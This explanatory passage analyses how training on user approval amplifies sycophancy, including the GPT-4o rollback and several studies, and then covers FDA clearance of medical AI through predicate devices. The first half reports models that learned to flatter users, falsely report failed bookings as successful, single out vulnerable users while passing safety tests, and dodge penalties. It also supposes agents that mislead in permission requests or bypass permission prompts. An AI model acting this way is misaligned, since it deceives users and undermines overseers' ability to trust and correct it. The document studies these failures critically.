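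OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The developer decides how much each one counts. Suppose a flattering answer loses one point for a mistake and gains half a point because users like it. It scores lower than a plain, correct answer, but would score higher if the developer tripled the weight on being liked.

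Users can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings.

### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. It combined several changes, including better use of feedback, users' stored memories and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

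The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, tending to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

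About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on responses had helped set the default personality for everyone else.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

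The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times report, gives a less flattering account of these events. In that account, the update won its user tests because people came back to ChatGPT more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. If the newspaper is right, the company accepted a risk its own staff had warned about. In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the doubts of people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour.

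OpenAI also relied on users' approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence in favor of launching the update. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, a model trained to earn that rating will probably also do well in a test that measures approval. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal a problem caused by the training.

### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. Stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

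OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as one of the company's usual ways of teaching its models. Neither statement compares the update with an otherwise identical one without the new signal, so it's impossible to tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let people choose among several default personalities.

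### When a reward makes a habit more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their result for a single prompt uses these symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y* | A possible response to the prompt |
| π₀(*y*) | The probability that the starting model gives response *y* |
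| *r*(*y*) | The reward for response *y* |
| β | The optimization strength, or how hard training pursues reward instead of staying close to the starting model |
| exp(β*r*(*y*)) | The exponential reward weight, which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power β × *r*(*y*) |
| *Z* | The average of that weight over the starting model's responses |
| πᵦ(*y*) | The probability of response *y* after training |
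| *g*(*y*) | 1 if the response shows the behaviour in question, 0 if it does not |

In the idealized version of training, the developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best solution is

πᵦ(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

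Training thus multiplies the old probability of each response by its weight, and dividing by *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The behaviour's new share is the total new probability of the responses that show it. This equals the average of *g* × exp(β*r*) under the starting model, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old share, which is the average of *g*, gives

new share − old share = Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

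Cov is the covariance under the starting model, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Since *Z* is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential reward weight under the starting model.

Suppose an agent uses one framing in 30 per cent of its requests, and this framing earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. At strength 1, the framing's weight is 2.718 and the others' weight is 1. *Z* is 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7, or about 1.515, and the covariance is 0.815 − 0.3 × 1.515, or about 0.361. Dividing the covariance by *Z* gives about 0.24, so the framing's share rises by about 24 percentage points, from 30 to about 54 per cent. At strength 2, the framing's weight is 7.389 and its share rises from 30 to 76 per cent.

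| Starting share | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

The effect of the reward depends heavily on how often the starting model already uses a framing. The same reward that raises a common framing to 54 per cent leaves a rare one at 2.7 per cent, and it cannot increase a framing that the model never uses.

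### How people's preferences produce the extra reward

A common way to build a reward model is to show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for such comparisons, an answer with one extra unit of reward wins about 73 per cent of the time. A much weaker preference can have the same effect if training optimises more strongly for reward. If people chose the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time, the reward gap would be only 0.2 units, but training at strength 5 would still raise that answer's share from 30 to about 54 per cent.

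Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models give higher scores to agreement than to correction. They used questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

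On most questions, then, the correction received a higher reward than agreement. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement received the higher reward and fell on the others. Training on people's preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

The average reward doesn't always determine whether training makes agreeing answers more or less common. Suppose corrections always get a reward of 1, while agreeing answers get 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. If agreeing answers start at 30 per cent, training at strength 0.1 lowers their share to 29 per cent. Training at strength 1 raises it to 71 per cent, because the rare answers with a reward of 5 get far more weight. A developer who sees sycophancy fall under light training therefore can't assume that it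 will keep falling under stronger training.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. In the 30 per cent example, that penalty is 1, equal to the extra reward the framing earns. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly.

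They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the belief in question. Thumbs ratings in a chatbot come from the people who wrote the prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

### When the order of events starts to matter

In the idealized result, the final share depends only on the starting model, the reward and the optimization strength, not on the order of events, so selection by approval is not path-dependent. For example, training twice at strength 1 with the same reward gives the same 76 per cent as training once at strength 2.

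Path dependence arises when the developer collects new ratings of the changed model's answers and trains on those. Suppose people like framings A and B equally and the starting model uses them equally often, but the first batch of ratings happens to give A an extra unit of reward. At strength 2, A's share rises to 88 per cent, so the next 100 ratings include only about 12 for B. At strength 5, they include fewer than one for B on average, and the developer may never find out that the first batch was misleading. If B had received the extra reward instead, the product would have ended up with B.

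The code editor Cursor runs repeated rounds of this kind. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an undated article by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how they trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Their training method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so they release a new version, collect data and train again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. A simplified version of their reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent.

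The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate rose mainly because the model stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected, which is probably what they wanted.

OpenAI had kept the old version of GPT-4o, so it was able to reverse the April update in about a day. A company that released a new version every few hours would find it harder to decide which one to restore.

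### Simulated users whose approval could be gamed

Before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested repeated rounds of training on ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the model on ratings of its latest answers.

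Some simulated users rewarded harmful answers. One who was tempted to use drugs gave a high rating for encouragement to use them. Another, who wanted to book a ticket, gave a low rating if the model said the booking had failed. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits and reporting failed bookings as successful.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in therapy-style conversations "gameable", meaning a harmful answer could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving suitable advice to almost everyone else. The covariance result allows for this because it applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can include what the user has revealed about themselves.

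Two fixes worked poorly. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety examples, which in some runs made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about its failures and tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

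Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the damage. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. An average over many prompts hardly changes if a model behaves badly only towards a few people.

No real person took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users gameable. The experiment is good evidence that repeated training can find such users if they exist, but it can't show how common they are or how strongly real ratings would reward the same answers.

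### What later studies found with real people

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment Meta ran on its live chatbot, Meta AI. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave this prediction, and randomly assigned users to one of them.

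Users sent 9.7 per cent more hearts to the version that gave the prediction a small weight, and 28 per cent more to the version that gave it a larger one. Only about one message in 1,000 normally received a heart, so the larger increase amounts to roughly one extra heart per 3,600 messages. Even so, the chatbot's tone became noticeably more positive and bubbly. When the researchers gave the prediction too much weight, the chatbot ended conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

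Both versions also scored lower on Meta's own measures of helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more in the version with the larger weight. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than OpenAI's rollback, but the study measured reactions and tone, not sycophancy itself.

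Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, support the same conclusion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete messages to a romantic partner, which the user then sent. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

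Among conversations that people chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher than usual share of thumbs-up. The covariance result requires this kind of correlation, although the study did not test what training on those ratings would do. The researchers add that some people may really want to defer to an AI model. Others regretted the messages they had sent, and a rating given before the consequences would not reflect that regret.

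Approval is probably a better guide when people can check the work. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, but someone who asks for advice about a marriage may wait years to learn whether it was good. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that users are the most faithful judges of a coding agent and relatively hard to fool, because they judge its work by whether it is useful. Training on their feedback raised a model's score on one private test by 13.3 percentage points.

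### Sycophancy that was there before the ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the view that training on users' approval causes sycophancy. It tests three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and the second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion. The third covers social sycophancy, such as validating users or avoiding direct advice.

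The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at three points: before any fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after training on people's preferences.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 66 → 53 → 48 | 78 → 61 → 64 | 59 → 51 → 45 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 72 → 85 → 92 |
| Social sycophancy | 41 → 77 → 74 | 53 → 84 → 88 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

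Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Social sycophancy was substantial before any fine-tuning, and it generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example answers. OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions rose most after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

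Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than people's preferences do. However, stronger models already trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers, which could have introduced some approval-driven sycophancy. The three models studied are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the preference training used live thumbs ratings from a chatbot's users.

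These results are compatible with the covariance result, which allows preference training to increase or decrease sycophancy. They also make the starting share more important, because if a model already agrees with users most of the time before anyone rates it, a modest reward for agreement has a lot of existing agreement to amplify.

### How developers and researchers test for it in 2026

Sycophancy tests now cover several behaviours, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a wide range of these tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from before the GPT-6 series. With no special instructions, the model sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. It was also far more positive about a piece of work if the user had said they liked it.

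They then instructed the model to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions stayed at 53 to 54 per cent whatever the instructions, but it varied greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

| Instructions | Accuracy after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

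In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the objective version an average of 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. A company that chose among these versions by user ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

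The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the model without special instructions. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone. If people mainly disliked the tone, a developer might be able to make a model both accurate and well liked. In email-writing tasks with another 198 people, the instructions made no detectable difference to the quality of the final email.

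*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) presents a benchmark for sycophancy in personal agents that builds up over time and persists between conversations. An agent that stores a user's mistaken belief can act on it long after the conversation in which it agreed with the user.

A low sycophancy score isn't always good. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at revising its answers when it should. A model that never revised its answers when challenged would pass a test in which the user is always wrong, but it would also keep its mistakes when a user correctly pointed them out.

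### From answers to permission requests

All this evidence concerns answers, and no published study seems to have trained an agent on people's replies to its permission requests and measured how the requests changed. The covariance result would apply to requests too, but whether training would make the requests more misleading depends on how their wording affects approval and what else the developer rewards.

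Wording can affect approval. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short prompt approved more unsafe requests than those who saw the most informative one, and slightly more legitimate requests (91.7 against 85.8 per cent). A reward for approval would therefore favour the short prompt for both kinds of request.

Suppose an agent uses the short prompt for 30 per cent of unsafe requests and the informative one for the rest, and its reward is the approval rate. The reward is then 0.308 higher for the short prompt (0.550 − 0.242). In the idealized result, the short prompt's share rises to 37 per cent at strength 1 and to 90 per cent at strength 10. Some philosophers would call this manipulation even though nobody told the agent to leave out the details.

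The effect could be much smaller in practice. Claude Code's users already approve 97 per cent of prompts, so even a perfect framing could raise the approval rate by only 0.03. At strength 10, that gain would raise a framing's share from 30 to about 37 per cent. Software also writes many prompts from a fixed template that training can't alter, though an agent could still learn which commands to combine and when to ask.

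The closest real case involves clarifying questions rather than permissions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made. The agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell, and the developers noticed and changed the reward.

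The company had wanted the agent to ask about unclear instructions, so a single question could look reasonable. It was clear only from the trend that the agent was also asking questions to avoid a penalty. People might not object to an agent that checks with them often, so this behaviour is hard to detect from ratings alone.

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to ask better questions, using simulated users. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent that asked nothing solved 22.4 per cent of software tasks with missing details. With a model trained to ask useful questions, it solved 36.8 per cent after asking an average of 3.0 questions. GPT-5 had a similar success rate but asked 5.1 questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trained models that could decide when to stop tended to ask too few questions and missed information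 they needed. Rewards can therefore make an agent ask more or fewer questions.

Asking less can have different results when the request is for permission to act. When Cursor's editing model predicts that a user will reject a suggestion, it shows nothing and the code stays as it was. An agent that predicts a refusal could drop the action, but it could also look for a way to carry it out without a permission prompt. Both would raise its approval rate, so a developer could not tell from that rate alone which had happened.

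Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks and rewarding only one for approvals. They could then compare the risky actions each copy took without asking and the details it left out when it did ask, and question users afterwards about what they thought they had approved. If the rewarded copy won more approvals but its users understood less, the reward would have selected for misleading requests. If its users understood just as much, the agent might have learned to propose better actions.

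## Medical AI cleared by comparison with earlier devices

In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can base its request for approval on an earlier approval. Under the 510(k) route, the maker asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow the device because it is similar enough to one already on the market. Most medical AI reaches American hospitals this way, including software that looks for tumours or signs of stroke in scans.

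### How one clearance supports the next

Suppose a company has a neural network that finds bleeding in brain scans, and an older program already does this with hand-written rules. The company names the older program as its predicate, the device it wants the FDA to compare with its own. It argues that both have the same intended use, or medical purpose. Because the two programs work differently, it must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and that its program is as safe and effective as the predicate.

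FDA reviewers can put the application on hold and ask for more data. If they find the two programs "substantially equivalent", the company can sell the new one, and another company can name it as a predicate. If they don't, the company has to try another route or drop the product.

A maker with no suitable predicate can file a De Novo request if the device's risk is low or moderate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device and sets special controls, which every later device in the category must meet. The new device can then serve as a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide clinical evidence about the device itself.

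The FDA updated its official list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's log of device news. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the list.

| Route | What the maker argues | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to a predicate | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | The device is new, and general rules plus special controls can make it safe enough | 40 | 2.5% |
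| Premarket approval | Evidence about this device shows that it is safe and effective | 21 | 1.3% |

The count is approximate. FDA explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that it finds these devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, so it misses some. It also lists each authorization separately, so a product can appear more than once.

### Tracing the predicates

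In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates, or earlier devices used for comparison, of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third were compared directly with a predicate that had no AI. For some haematology and radiology devices, the last predecessor with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered this a safety concern.

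*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 used the 510(k) route, and the researchers could identify a main predicate for 155. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of predicates would pass through four or five generations in a decade.

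The 155 devices had 141 different predicates. The FDA had authorized four of these through De Novo and cleared the other 137 through 510(k), so nearly all the predicates had themselves been cleared by comparison with an earlier device.

Fifty of the 141 predicates, or 35 per cent, were not on the FDA's AI list, so Almarie and colleagues counted them as conventional devices. Some may contain AI not mentioned in their summaries, which would make the true share of conventional devices lower.

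Fourteen predicates each supported two of the year's devices, and the other 127 supported one each. The researchers infer that most predicates support only one later device, but one year of data can't show this, because a predicate from 2022 could also have supported devices in 2023 or 2025. Judging by these figures, makers do seem to prefer recent predicates to a few famous early ones.

Performance can decline gradually over a long chain of clearances. Suppose reviewers accepted any program that caught at most two percentage points fewer cases than its predicate. If the first program caught 90 per cent and each successor used the full allowance, the fifth successor would catch only 80 per cent, even though each program came close to its predicate. A fixed minimum for the whole category would prevent this. The FDA can set one through special controls, which apply regardless of which predicate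 a maker chooses.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether performance has slipped in this way, because only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases a device catches) and specificity (the share of unaffected people it correctly leaves unflagged).

### From one kind of stroke to 26 findings

The device category that began with ContaCT, a program from Viz.ai, shows how far later devices can move from the first. The FDA granted the De Novo request for ContaCT in February 2018. According to Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a copy of the public record, the program checks CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for a blocked large artery, which can cause a severe stroke. It compares measurements of the vessels with fixed thresholds and sends suspicious scans to a specialist.

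The decision created a category for triage software, which may flag a scan as urgent but may not give a diagnosis. ContaCT was the first device in the category, so the predicates of later devices should trace back to it. A maker can cite any suitable device already on the market, so the chain of predicates can branch.

| Device | What it looks for | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | A blocked large artery in the brain | First of its kind |
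| CuraRad-ICH | Bleeding inside the skull | A different emergency |
| A program for screening mammograms | Anything suspicious in the breast | Most patients are healthy, and the program reorders a radiologist's own list |
| Three devices from a2z Radiology AI | 26 findings in the abdomen and pelvis | Many conditions instead of one |

The FDA (2020) cleared CuraRad-ICH in April 2020 under the same product code as ContaCT. The mammogram program did a rather different job from ContaCT, which looks for strokes, so a comparison with ContaCT alone could not have shown whether the program's results were good. According to Innolitics, it caught 84.4 per cent of cases and flagged an estimated 6.4 per cent of all screening exams, a rate that compared well with how often radiologists call patients back for more tests.

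a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced in December that its three cleared devices covered 26 findings, each with its own definition and performance test. Testing findings separately is sensible, but a set of good results can still add up to a poor triage tool. If each of 26 detectors wrongly flagged 2 per cent of normal scans, and their errors were independent, a hospital using them all would see a false alarm on about 41 per cent of normal scans (1 − 0.98²⁶). With so many scans marked urgent, the flags would do little to help a radiologist decide which to read first. No comparison with a program that looks for one condition would reveal this problem, so reviewers have to examine the combined result as well.

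### How precedents influence what makers build

The FDA defines triage software as software that gives no information from its analysis beyond the flag. A company whose model can also locate or name the problem therefore has a reason to leave that ability out of its American product. The company Aidoc has 18 clearances for triage software under ContaCT's product code.

In Europe, a2z also sells a program that detects 182 findings and drafts the radiologist's report, but the FDA has not cleared it. In an October 2025 petition, the imaging company Harrison.ai called this kind of difference an "innovation gap". According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company claimed that makers narrow their American products to fit the clearance process. Harrison.ai wanted lighter rules, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Strict testing could also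 keep broad products off the American market, even if the FDA never compared them with earlier devices.

Speed is another reason to stay close to a precedent. In 2024 the median 510(k) review took 151 days and the median De Novo review took 372. Almarie and colleagues think the shorter reviews and lighter evidence requirements probably drew makers to 510(k). Only nine AI devices used De Novo that year, and a new kind of device is probably harder to review in any case, so the gap overstates the time a maker would save by describing the same product differently.

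How a maker describes its software also affects the evidence it needs. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes that software for detecting disease often needs a clinical performance assessment, while a technical test may be enough for a simple measuring tool. A company may therefore need less evidence if it can sell its program as a way to measure nodules without claiming that it finds them.

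Makers sometimes describe a device differently to customers than to the FDA. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared marketing material with public clearance summaries for 119 devices. For 15 of them (12.6 per cent), the marketing claimed AI abilities that the clearance did not cover, and another 6.7 per cent were debatable. Some companies may have exaggerated to customers, while others may have described AI to the FDA in conventional terms because their predicate was conventional. The comparison does not show which explanation applies to which device.

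FDA officials deliberately limited what triage software could do, and each company chose a product it could get through review. Together, these decisions favour many narrow tools that resemble earlier ones, without anyone having to plan it and whether or not hospitals would have preferred fewer, broader tools.

The same incentives may contribute to radiology's dominance, since companies in that field have hundreds of possible predicates. Radiology accounted for 74 per cent of the AI devices authorized in 2024. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth through 2025 was concentrated in specialties with many diagnostic images. But a large supply of digital images also makes AI easier to train, so developers would probably have favoured radiology even without precedent.

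This is weaker than lock-in, because a company with a new idea can still ask for a new category. In September 2026, for example, the FDA published a classification for machine-learning software that notifies clinicians about heart conditions.

### What a clearance says about patients

A device can match its predicate even if no one has shown that either helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device on the FDA's list in December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, one that collects new data according to a plan. Researchers had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission, for three devices.

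Lunde lists reliance on predicates as one reason for this, along with poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals. The figures cannot show how much each contributes. Some devices may also be useful without such a trial. If doctors already know that faster treatment helps stroke patients, a study showing that an alert saves 20 minutes may be enough.

Other evidence is also limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Just over half of the public summaries described how the maker had studied the device, and only six of those described a randomized trial. The median sample size was 300 among summaries that gave one.

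The FDA warns that the summaries leave out most of what a maker may submit, so a missing result does not mean that the maker never ran the test. This objection applies less to Lunde's finding, which comes from searches for trials and publications. But doctors and hospitals still have to choose devices without seeing the private files.

*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, points out that the FDA compares a device with its predicate, not with its current competitors. Two cleared programs could therefore give the same patient different results, and a doctor who switched between them might mistake the difference for a change in the disease.

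Makers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices (about 6 per cent) a total of 113 times. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. Because a recall can concern a cable or a display instead of an algorithm, these counts do not show whether long chains or changes of task make AI devices less safe.

### The case for precedent

Comparison with earlier devices can make decisions more consistent, because companies know what kind of evidence the FDA expects and reviewers do not have to invent a standard for each new stroke program. According to TechNation, the FDA proposed moving some detection software to the 510(k) route to streamline reviews, reduce the burden on companies and get devices to patients sooner. These were goals rather than measured results, although the shorter review times are consistent with them.

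The FDA's response to the Harrison.ai petition is the best evidence that the agency does not clear every device that resembles an earlier one. The American College of Radiology explained that the proposal would have let a company that already had a cleared device of a similar type launch another without a 510(k) review, provided the company monitored it after launch. A single clearance would then have worked much like a standing permission for later products.

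Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the plan. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) was among the opponents. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that a clearance covers one device and does not show that the company will develop the next one well. It added that the data and expertise needed for one disease may not carry over to another.

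The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) application that it eventually cleared under one product code. In each case the reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had authorization for similar software.

The FDA chose this example to defend its own role, and it covers only one product code. The holds show that reviewers asked for better evidence, but the reviewers may still have missed some problems. Even so, the holds are evidence against the idea that a predicate guarantees clearance. The official list doesn't show how often the FDA refuses clearance, because it contains only successful applications.

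Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective, but the FDA disagreed. When a program marks an area of a mammogram as suspicious, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it was right. If mistakes are this hard to notice, a low number of recalls is only weak evidence that the software works well.

### Approving changes in advance

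Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their software after it goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same, and that the agency generally requires a new submission for changes that need review. Makers can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device.

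The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025 and is not binding. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

A plan for a stroke program might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners if each new version still catches at least 90 per cent of cases in a set of test scans. The plan would not let the company add a detector for brain tumours. Like a saved rule in Claude Code, the plan allows later actions without another request, but it requires each one to pass a test.

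The test has to account for repeated attempts. Suppose a retrained version is slightly too weak but has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tries ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The company could then release that version and still comply with the plan as written. Limiting the number of attempts, or requiring fresh test scans for the final version, would reduce this risk.

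The law also limits how such changes can become precedents. If another company cites the stroke program as its predicate, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally reviewed, not one the maker later changed under the plan. Otherwise, a change that no reviewer had examined could become the standard for another company's product.

Few makers used predetermined change control plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 per cent, and suggest that companies were unsure how to write them. The FDA has continued to encourage the plans, and recommended them to Harrison.ai as a way to get some of what it had petitioned for. In June 2026 the FDA published a classification for imaging software, with the phrase "with predetermined change control plan" in the classification's name. Later makers who want to use that classification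 will probably need a plan, so one company's approach may come to be expected of others.

Generative AI may soon test how much the first approval in a category matters. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses it. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices, including by combining benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. If the FDA authorizes the first one through De Novo, it will write special controls with that product in mind, and later companies will compare their products with it. A chatbot for patients and a program that drafts radiology reports would raise different safety questions, so the controls could depend a good deal on which company applies first. The FDA could revise the controls later, but by then other companies might have built their products to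 meet them.
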